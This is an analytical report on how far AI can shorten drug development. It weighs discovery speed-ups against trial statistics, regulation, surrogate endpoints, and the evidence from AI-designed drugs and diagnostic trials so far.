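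Anthropic's tenfold figure covers only some elements of discovery, so the overall saving would be smaller. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes one such element, the design of small proteins that bind to a target protein. This normally takes a specialist weeks or months per target. The company gave two Claude models 15 targets, and Claude worked for 24 to 48 hours with almost no human help. Outside laboratories made and tested the designs, and found working ones for 14 of the 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

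That result is impressive, but Anthropic calls designing a strong binder "just the first step" towards a drug-like molecule, and the laboratory tests still take weeks. Cutting the design work from two months to two days would shorten a 12-year project by just under two months.

Faster paperwork could save a similar amount of time. A guest on the Cheeky Pint podcast said that the report on a clinical study normally takes about nine weeks to write, but that Claude produced one in five minutes and a person then spent a few days checking it. Nine weeks is between 2% and 3% of seven years. Trials involve many documents and contracts, so such savings could add up, but only where the paperwork was holding up the rest of the work.

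### The first cure and the number of cures

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up the development of one drug, but not how many drugs companies can develop at the same time, and AI could raise that number a lot. Suppose 600 new drugs enter human trials each year and 8% succeed, giving 48 approvals a year, close to the recent American figure. If AI doubled both the number of drugs entering trials and the success rate, approvals would rise to 192 a year. The first of the extra drugs would still take about seven years to get through trials and review.

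Testing more candidates can bring forward the first cure for a particular disease, but the wait can't be shorter than the time it takes to test one candidate. Suppose companies start testing one candidate a year, each with a 10% chance of working, and each test takes seven years. On average the tenth candidate is the first to succeed, and it finishes 16 years after the first one started. With ten candidates a year, there is a 65% chance that at least one from the first year's batch works, in which case the cure arrives after seven years. If AI also raises each candidate's chance of working to 30%, the chance of a cure from that first batch rises to 97%.

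This example assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue. If ten Alzheimer's drugs all target the same protein and the protein turns out not to cause the disease, all ten will probably fail.

Drug companies also have to pay for the tests. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, which builds AI systems for running trials. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* repeats his story of offering a drug company an exciting candidate from a university and hearing, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." Liu would gain if drug companies came to see trials as the problem, but the table above independently supports his account, because a company must pay to put about 13 drugs into trials, on average, for each one it sells.

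A company in that position would gain little from more drug candidates but a lot from a higher success rate. Mahajan hopes to reduce the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70% by predicting which patients will respond to which drug. The same number of trials would then produce six times as many successful drugs. He gives the example of Artera AI, which won FDA approval for a model that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone-blocking therapy. The company trained the model on stored specimens from old trials. But Mahajan admits it isn't obvious that this kind of work has proved worthwhile yet.

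### Estimates for laboratory research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to estimate how much AI could speed up this research. It divides a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the paper. Only one, running the experiments, is physical. Because the project ends at publication, the estimates do not cover drug trials or approval.

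The team then searched the literature and collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3x or very large (above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones). They used these clusters to choose figures for two scenarios. In the first, current AI would make both kinds of work about twice as fast. In the second, highly autonomous future systems would make physical work up to 25 times faster and cognitive work up to 100 times faster.

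To turn these factors into a project length, they used a relative of Amdahl's law:

total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Non-compressible time is the time that cells, animals or patients need, whatever anyone does. The paper's example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, including 3 months of biological waiting. Current AI shortens the project to 19.5 months, and the future systems shorten it to 3.6 months, including the 3 months of waiting. If AI makes only the cognitive work 100 times faster, the project still takes about a year.

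The tenfold result depends on biological waiting taking only three months. The eight senior researchers the team surveyed had led projects that took 72 months on average, including 52 months of cognitive work. If 12 of the other 20 months had been biological waiting, the formula would give almost 13 months, which is between five and six times faster.

The inputs could be too high or too low. Some of the largest speed-ups come from companies describing their own products, and many cover a single task, such as a data analysis that took five minutes instead of ten to twelve hours. But models have improved greatly since August 2025, so 2x is probably now too low for work done at a computer.

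The eight researchers were most doubtful about the projected gains where Amodei expects the most from AI. Seven of the eight thought 100x was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought it was too high for that too. Seven of the eight also thought 25x was too high for running experiments. The researchers found huge gains more believable for administrative work, such as ethics approval and writing papers. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

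Eight people are a very small sample, and experts may underrate a machine that would do their jobs. But some of their objections are hard to dismiss. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had needed to see an intervention's effects after three months.

Waiting for reviews and approvals also takes up a lot of research time. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite evidence that peer review takes 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a paper, and that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. AI could in principle remove most of that delay, but only if journals and ethics committees allowed it.

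### Do better drugs make trials fast?

Amodei's answer to Amdahl's law is that AI will speed up trials too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argues that AI-designed drugs will have larger effects and fewer side effects, and that drugs with larger effects need smaller and cheaper trials. The statistics of trials allow a fairly exact test of this.

In a trial that measures survival, researchers compare the death rate among patients who get the drug with the rate among those who don't, the control group. The first rate divided by the second is the hazard ratio, or HR. An HR of 0.8 means that at any given time, patients on the drug are dying at a rate 20% lower. The statistician David Schoenfeld worked out how many deaths a trial must record, across both groups, to detect a given HR reliably:

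events needed = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The 4 applies when the two groups are the same size. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the drug does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The numerator is about 31.4, so the trial needs about 630 deaths at an HR of 0.8 and about 65 at an HR of 0.5.

The trial has to run until enough patients have died, so its length also depends on how quickly they die. The table below shows the wait in a trial of 1,000 patients, half of them on the drug, if all of them join on the first day and death rates stay constant.

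| Control patients who die in a year | Drug cuts death rate by 20% | Drug cuts death rate by half |
|---|---|---|
| About 18% | 5.6 years | 5 months |
| About 10% | 11 years | 11 months |
| About 2% | 56 years | 4.5 years |

Amodei is clearly right about aggressive diseases. A trial could show within months that a drug halved deaths from an advanced cancer. But in the bottom row, where only 2% of untreated patients die in a year, even an excellent drug needs more than four years in a trial of this size. A company can shorten the wait by recruiting more people, which is why heart disease trials often enrol 10,000 or more, but recruitment also takes time and money.

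A drug that works better than expected can also make a trial longer, because deaths occur more slowly. Suppose researchers expect an HR of 0.8, plan to stop at 630 deaths, and have patients like those in the top row. If the drug instead halves the death rate, the 630th death comes after 7 years rather than 5.6. But an independent committee usually reviews the results during the trial and can stop it early if the benefit is overwhelming.

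Once a treatment that halves deaths becomes standard care, doctors cannot ethically withhold it from the control group, so patients in the next trial die half as often from the start. A trial of the same size would then need 11 years to show a further 20% improvement. If AI produced a series of good cancer drugs, each would make the next one slower to prove on survival alone, a delay that no committee could remove.

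Safety testing sets a separate minimum for the size of a trial. As a rule of thumb, if 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. They may learn very little about rare harms from a trial small enough to stop after 65 deaths. That is acceptable for patients who would otherwise die within the year, but much less so for a pill that healthy people might take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's.

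Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster clinical trials, made the best-known criticism of Amodei's position in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She says he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes the same time whether the drug is good or bad. She also says he predicted that trials will take one year, but in the transcript of the Dwarkesh Podcast, it is the host, Dwarkesh Patel, who supposes a year for the sake of argument. Amodei had said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast."

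Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, particularly in older women. Researchers can reproduce it well in rats, which helps them choose drugs that work, and 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials, which suggests that reliable drugs aren't enough to make trials easy. To show that a drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare and unpredictable, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

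The example shows that a high success rate does not by itself make trials short or attractive. It applies less to drugs with very large effects, since Schoenfeld's formula works for fractures as well as deaths. Osteoporosis also has cheap and fairly good drugs, which gives companies another reason not to develop new ones. Teslo is right about some diseases and Amodei about others, and Amodei's list includes both kinds. Advanced pancreatic cancer belongs in the top row of the table and early heart disease in the bottom row.

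The drug industry's reaction to Amodei's investor video was mostly about trials. Ricks, the Eli Lilly chief executive, replied on X within two days that the prediction would be amazing but was unlikely to come true. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, quotes his reason: "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that determines how long the whole process takes. Ricks expects progress to be steady and incremental. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in medicine, called the ten-year goal impossible, as did Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, according to Constantin. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease was more realistic.

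### How the COVID-19 vaccines went so fast

Faster design would have saved almost no time even on Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, although the COVID-19 vaccines are the usual counterexample to this caution. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna settled the design two days later, injected the first volunteer on 16 March and began phase 3 on 27 July. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, a week after Pfizer's. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the authorisation.

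Several other things made the speed possible:

- Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to aim at.
- Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.
- Companies started each phase before the previous one had fully finished, and regulators examined data as it came in.
- Tens of thousands of people volunteered within weeks.
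- The virus was spreading so widely that participants soon caught it, and a vaccine's effect on infections showed up within weeks of injection.

Money and willing regulators could reproduce some of this for other diseases. But cases appeared as quickly as they did because of the pandemic, and no amount of money could make them appear that quickly in an Alzheimer's trial.

The vaccines also show that a treatment with a huge effect may still need a large trial. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, and Schoenfeld's formula suggests that fewer than ten infections would have been enough to show that it gave some protection. Pfizer enrolled about 43,000 people and counted 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group. Regulators wanted to know how large the protection was, and they required a median of two months' safety follow-up. Even so, doctors confirmed a rare side effect, inflammation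 of the heart, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Amodei told Patel that getting the vaccine to everyone took a year and a half, which he treats as evidence that even very fast medicine has limits.

### Measuring benefit sooner

For slow diseases, the most promising way to shorten trials is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for outcomes such as death or fracture. HIV trials do this successfully by measuring the amount of virus in the blood, which responds to treatment within weeks, instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS.

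Surrogates also affect which diseases attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half of those for solid tumours. Private research spending on blood cancers was 112% higher. The authors estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%, partly because more of its patent term remains. If AI makes discovery cheap for every disease, companies will probably still test their new drugs first on the diseases where they can get results quickly.

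Relying on a bad surrogate can harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when researchers later ran a large trial that counted deaths, they found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

Before using a marker as a surrogate for patient benefit, researchers therefore have to show that when a drug changes the marker, patients benefit by a predictable amount, not just that the marker is associated with the disease. They can learn this only from completed trials that measured both the marker and the benefit. Amodei lists surrogates among the things he wants regulators to prepare for. AI can search old trial data for markers that people missed, but those trials must have followed patients for long enough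 to see what happened to them.

Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, which the FDA did at the end of 2025. She attributes the delay to companies' incentives and the approval process rather than the science. Different companies held the trial data, few people had an incentive to pay for a measure that all their competitors could then use, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque. AI could help with the analysis, but it could not have made rival companies share their data.

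Surrogates are probably least reliable for the most original drugs, such as the new kinds of treatment that Amodei expects, because researchers validate a surrogate on existing drugs. A drug that works in a completely different way might change the marker without helping patients, or help them without changing the marker.

### What regulators could change, and what they have changed

Amodei and Teslo agree that the rules need reform. Amodei told Patel that the present system was built for "drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects", and in his June 2026 essay he warns that AI will "simply jam or overload" it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI substitutes for some tests, so that these can be used as soon as they work. His candidates include predicting toxicity without testing on several animal species, choosing doses with computer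 models, and using synthetic control arms. In a synthetic control arm, researchers compare patients on the drug with records of similar patients from earlier trials, so they need fewer new volunteers. Amodei also wants faster approval for drugs that work extremely well.

Synthetic control arms could help most where recruitment is slow, as in rare diseases. But the past patients may have been healthier or sicker than those in the trial, or received different care, in ways nobody recorded. These differences hardly matter if a drug's effect is enormous, but they could easily account for the whole result if it appears to cut deaths by 20%.

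Teslo would first speed up the earliest trials, because AI needs human data from them to design better drugs. In the United States, a company usually needs clearance from both the FDA and an ethics board before giving a new drug to a person. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval. The company notifies the regulator, which can still stop a study. People in the industry have told Teslo that this gets trials started about twice as fast. The evidence is informal, but adopting the Australian system would cost little, and the benefit wouldn't depend on AI working as promised.

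In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, sensibly argue that the FDA should name the uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve, and accept a model or a smaller study wherever that would resolve it. Laboratory comparison may be enough for a near-copy of an existing biological drug, but an Alzheimer's drug that works by a mechanism no one has tried in people would still need a real trial.

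They also say that regulators should check AI models against what happens to patients, which will take years. If an AI system predicted that 20 drugs would work and all 20 did, a regulator could be 95% confident that such predictions are right at least 86% of the time. But companies would first have to run 20 full sets of trials to establish that record. The first drugs from powerful AI will therefore benefit least from regulators' trust in its predictions.

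The FDA has already moved on several fronts:

- In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model used in an application is credible.
- In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some drugs, starting with antibodies.
- In June 2025 it created vouchers that are meant to cut its review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two.
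- In October 2025 it proposed dropping most human efficacy trials for near-copies of biological drugs.
- In February 2026 its leaders said that it would normally ask for one main trial of a new drug, with supporting evidence, where two had been the standard.
- In spring 2026, according to Delaney (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, it asked for comments on using AI in early trials and on finding new uses for existing drugs.

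The vouchers could save most of a year. Requiring one main trial instead of two will probably save more money than time, because companies often run the two at the same time. None of these changes shortens how long researchers must follow patients.

An optimistic but plausible timeline for a drug against a fast-moving cancer might be six months for discovery, one year for phase 1, two years each for phases 2 and 3, and four months for review. That totals just under six years, so a drug whose design began in January 2027 could be approved in late 2032. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's might need five years in phase 3, even if the other stages took no longer. It would then be approved in late 2035, about a year before Amodei's deadline.

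## What has AI delivered to patients so far?

As of early December 2026, the FDA has not approved any AI-originated drug, meaning one for which an AI system mainly chose the molecule or its target in the body. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists several candidates in large trials, and the FDA is expected to decide on the most advanced of them in March 2027. AI has reached patients sooner through software that helps doctors read scans, though the best trial of it did not measure deaths.

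The AI-designed drugs that are finishing trials now must have entered them years ago, so their makers used much weaker AI than today's. The drugs' record shows how often success on a computer or in a dish has carried over to patients, but it can't refute a forecast about powerful AI.

### The drugs closest to approval

Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda now owns it. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Another trial tested it against deucravacitinib, a pill already on sale that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Campbell's *EADV 2026* (2026) reports that zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients and deucravacitinib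 in 13.9%. Nearly 3,000 people took part in the phase 3 programme, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

These are strong results, and the trials needed no surrogate endpoint because patients can see the benefit themselves. Whether AI deserves the credit is much less clear. Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 helps against psoriasis, so AI did not find the target. Nimbus chose the molecule, which it identified in 2020, by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of machine learning and physics-based simulation. Such simulations use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind, and chemists used them long before the current AI boom. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said he would not call the compound the "first AI-approved drug". Zasocitinib is at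 best a borderline case of an AI-discovered drug, although many headline writers will probably ignore this if the FDA approves it.

Rentosertib has a much stronger claim to the label. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within three or four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a specialist AI drug company, used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as the target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. The company went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The paper also describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

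The phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each in 14.8% of patients, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial.

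Insilico designed this trial mainly to test safety, and each group had only about 18 people. Two patients, neither on the highest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. A single error of that size would move the average of an 18-person group by over 30 mL. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, warned that the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

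Promising early results in lung fibrosis have failed to hold up in larger trials before. In a 12-week trial of another drug, ziritaxestat, published in 2018, 17 patients on the drug gained an average of 8 mL of lung capacity, while six on placebo lost an average of 87 mL. The drug then showed no benefit in two phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients, and its makers abandoned it in 2021.

Rentosertib is now undergoing the same test. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first phase 3 patient had received a dose. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and its main endpoint is the yearly decline in lung capacity (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. Insilico had chosen its candidate by February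 2021, which puts the start of the project in about 2019. Even if all goes well, getting from target to phase 3 result will have taken about ten years, although AI made the first stage unusually fast.

A third candidate, Generate Biomedicines' GB-0895, is an antibody for severe asthma that patients would inject every six months. Each of its two phase 3 trials should enrol 786 people, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer.

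### Failures and success rates

REC-994, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, was one of the best-known early candidates. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. Researchers had switched off a disease-linked gene in human cells, photographed the cells and used software to find existing compounds that made them look healthy again. Recursion then tested one of those compounds, REC-994, in 62 patients, comparing two doses with a placebo over 12 months.

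In September 2024 Recursion reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans of patients on the higher dose showed encouraging trends. Longer follow-up did not confirm those trends, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. The software had correctly identified a compound that made diseased cells look normal in a dish, but the compound did not clearly benefit patients.

A Verge Genomics drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, also failed to get beyond an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes this setback and concludes that AI-developed drugs do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later.

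The most widely quoted figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which counted the trials that AI-discovered drugs had completed by the end of 2023. The table compares these counts with the industry averages for 2011 to 2020. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates consistent with results from so few trials.

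| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Range that fits the count | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | None completed | Unknown | 58% |

The phase 1 advantage is probably real, though its size depends on the comparison. The usual phase 1 success rate is about 70% according to an FDA guide, compared with 52% in the table. If AI-discovered drugs also had a true success rate of 70%, they would do this well by luck only about 4% of the time. An advantage in phase 1 also makes sense because AI is fairly good at predicting which molecules will be toxic.

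We can conclude almost nothing from four successes in ten phase 2 trials. If AI-discovered drugs were no better than the average of 29%, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing at least that many successes. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29% would take about 140 completed trials. Yet phase 2 would best show whether AI picks better targets than people do. Zasocitinib, which some people count as AI-discovered, has since succeeded in phase 3.

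Selective labelling can also distort these comparisons. There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, and a company that wants to impress investors with its technology has a reason to use the label loosely. If companies apply it more readily to drugs that succeed, the success rate will look higher than it is.

### Did AI make the melanoma vaccine?

The most striking cancer result that people credited to AI in 2026 came from a personalised vaccine called intismeran, made by Moderna and Merck. It is meant for people whose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has been cut out but may return. The companies make a different vaccine for each patient:

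1. A laboratory sequences DNA from the patient's tumour and from healthy tissue, and compares the two to find the tumour's mutations.
2. Some mutations change proteins in the cancer cells. Fragments of these altered proteins, called neoantigens, can show the immune system which cells to attack.
3. A machine-learning algorithm predicts which neoantigens the patient's immune system is most likely to respond to, and selects up to 34. The best choice varies because people differ in the molecules that display such fragments on their cells.
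4. Moderna writes the instructions for the selected neoantigens into one strand of mRNA. After the injection, the patient's own cells make the fragments, and the immune system learns to recognise them.

In the phase 3 trial, all 1,137 patients received pembrolizumab, a standard immunotherapy. Two-thirds also got the vaccine, and the rest got a placebo. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that after two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.58, which corresponds to the 42% reduction in the title. It is too early to know whether vaccinated patients live longer.

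When the companies announced in August that the trial had succeeded, many people in Silicon Valley posted that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines, a claim the publication Transformer called "a huge stretch". Moderna (2017) announced the first injection of a patient in November 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so today's chatbots had nothing to do with the original design.

Machine learning did contribute to the vaccine, however. In *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI*, Holen (2023), who led cancer drug development at Moderna, describes how the company used it to choose the neoantigens and schedule the manufacture of thousands of individual batches. This was specialised AI that a drug maker used for particular steps, so it provides little evidence of what a frontier AI developer's general-purpose model can do.

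The trial also can't show how much the algorithm contributed, because it compared the whole vaccine with a placebo. In *A New Vaccine Can Prevent the Return of Melanoma* (Hurt, 2026), the immunologist Inge Marie Svane suggests that the benefit might come from the mRNA itself, or the fatty particles that carry it, rather than from the chosen neoantigens. If she is right, a vaccine with poorly chosen neoantigens might have worked nearly as well.

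Researchers ran the algorithm on 29 colorectal tumours for which they already knew which neoantigens the patients' immune cells attacked. It selected 26 of the 64 known neoantigens, including at least one in 18 of the 29 patients, according to Switzerland Omics' *Designing a patient-specific mRNA cancer vaccine* (2026). That is a useful result because a tumour can contain hundreds of mutations, but the algorithm still missed more than half of the known neoantigens. To measure what the algorithm adds for patients, researchers would need a trial with a third group whose vaccine contained neoantigens selected by a simpler rule. Moderna has little commercial reason to pay for such a trial.

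A fair test of the claim that AI did something would require four things:

- *A named step and system.* "AI helped" could mean that it chose the target or that it wrote the paperwork. A dated record of who did what would prevent people from crediting a model with work done before it existed.
- *A comparison without the AI.* Another team, or an older method, should attempt the same step with the same knowledge and budget.
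- *A full count of time and attempts.* One celebrated early case was an AI-designed molecule that blocks a protein called DDR1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model, and that the project relied on extensive earlier knowledge of the target. Failed projects belong in the count too.
- *The right outcome.* If the claim is about health, somebody has to measure health.

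Comparing results with and without AI is difficult in drug discovery, because nobody runs the same ten-year project twice. It is much easier in diagnosis, where researchers can randomly assign patients to doctors who use AI or doctors who don't.

### Trials of AI in diagnosis

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial comes closest to meeting all four requirements. A team led from Lund University randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, commercial software rated each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

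Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

As with any screening, some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. The best indicator of health in this trial is therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because a woman notices symptoms. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

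The study's headline accuracy figure is sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught. It rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Most of that rise came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and a little from the 11 fewer that appeared later. Sensitivity would have risen even if many of the 76 were harmless. The trial, which did not measure deaths, gives good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse, and weaker evidence that it improves health.

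The most relevant evidence about a frontier AI developer's model comes from clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study therefore showed better care but did not establish that patients' health improved, which is hard to detect because most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway. Both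 partners had an interest in a good result, since OpenAI supplied the model and Penda had built the tool.

Members of the public seem to benefit much less from chatbots than trained clinicians do. In an Oxford-led study, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports that the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care.

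The problem lay mostly in the conversations. People left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several, they often failed to pick it out. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The trial tested 2024 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Current models are far better at asking follow-up questions, so the numbers are out of date. The gap between the information a model can provide and what its users get from it is still a good reason to test models with real users. The trial measured the accuracy of participants' judgements, but it could not measure health because none of them were ill.

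Microsoft's study of its system MAI-DxO shows how accurate AI diagnosis can be under controlled conditions. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

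A lead that large is hard to dismiss, but the patients were simulated. In a version of the test that Microsoft released in 2025, another AI model supplied information from the patients' records and made up plausible results for any test that the original doctors had not ordered. Real patients forget things and may not want the next test. Journals also choose unusual cases, many of which a generalist would refer to a specialist in practice. MAI-DxO was very accurate, but the study did not test whether patients would do better if doctors used it.

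### Which organisations produced these results?

The table groups the main results by the kind of organisation that produced them. Moderna and Merck appear separately because they use AI as one tool among many.

| Producer | Work | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developer | OpenAI, with Penda Health | Clinicians' errors, and whether patients felt better |
| Affiliate or investor | Microsoft's MAI-DxO | Accuracy on simulated cases |
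| Specialist biotech firm | Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Health: clearer skin |
| Specialist biotech firm | Rentosertib (Insilico) | Safety and lung capacity |
| Specialist biotech firm | REC-994 (Recursion) | Safety, with brain scans as a sign of benefit |
| Drug and vaccine makers | Melanoma vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Health: recurrence or death |
| Universities and hospitals | Swedish mammography trial | Accuracy, workload and interval cancers |
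| Universities and hospitals | Oxford chatbot trial | Accuracy of the public's judgements |

The two clearest improvements in health came from companies that do not train general-purpose models, and it is uncertain how much AI contributed to either. These cases support the modest claim that AI helps develop new treatments, but they are almost no evidence that a frontier AI developer will itself bring about cures.

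The three best-known developers now do their own biology research, but mostly at a much earlier stage. OpenAI built a specialised model with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Sam Altman has personally funded, and used it to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In August 2025 it reported that the redesigned proteins produced over 50 times more of certain stem-cell markers in the laboratory than the originals. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40%. Both results could be useful to researchers, but neither is a treatment.

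Google DeepMind has the longest record in biology, mainly because of AlphaFold. It also worked with Google Research and Yale on a model of how individual cells behave. In October 2025 the group reported that the model had predicted a drug combination that would make some tumours more visible to the immune system, and that it had worked in human cells in the laboratory. DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, has partnerships with large drug makers. Demis Hassabis said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, and a year later he moved the target to the end of 2026.

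Anthropic started later and works largely through other institutions. Outside laboratories have tested protein designs for it, but its main effort has been to make Claude useful to scientists. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the largest private funders of biomedical research in the United States, and the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation known for its detailed brain maps. At its Janelia campus in Virginia, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is developing AI agents that work with laboratory instruments and analysis software. At the Allen Institute, groups of Claude agents are meant to combine different kinds of biological data and help plan experiments. Anthropic hopes they will reduce months of analysis to hours.

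Both institutes produce large amounts of carefully measured data, which critics of the AI companies say medicine lacks. Neither sells drugs, so a discovery made there would still need a company to develop it and pay for the trials.

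## How did earlier promises to defeat disease turn out?

AI's medical results are too few and too early to show whether the larger promises will come true. But people have promised to defeat diseases many times before, and many of their deadlines have passed. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they call the share of those cases with a given outcome the base rate. If one in ten such promises came true, 10% is a sensible first estimate for a new one, before anyone considers how it differs from the earlier ones.

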